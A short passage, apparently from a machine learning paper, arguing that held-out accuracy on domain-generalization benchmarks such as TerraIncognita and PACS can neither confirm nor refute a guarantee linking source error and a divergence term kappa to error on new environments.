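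The same difficulty limits what we can conclude from a held-out score about the hoped-for guarantee that low source error and a small $\kappa$ ensure low error on new environments. An accuracy of 48.9% on TerraIncognita doesn't refute it, because we don't know whether $\kappa$ was small. Refuting it requires showing that the same network has low source error, a small estimated $\kappa$ and high test error. The decomposition by Galstyan and colleagues comes closer to this than an accuracy table does, although a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find.

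Good scores can't establish a guarantee of low risk on new environments, because each score covers only one environment. Leaving out each of the four PACS styles in turn trains four networks on different sources, and no network is tested on more than one new style.
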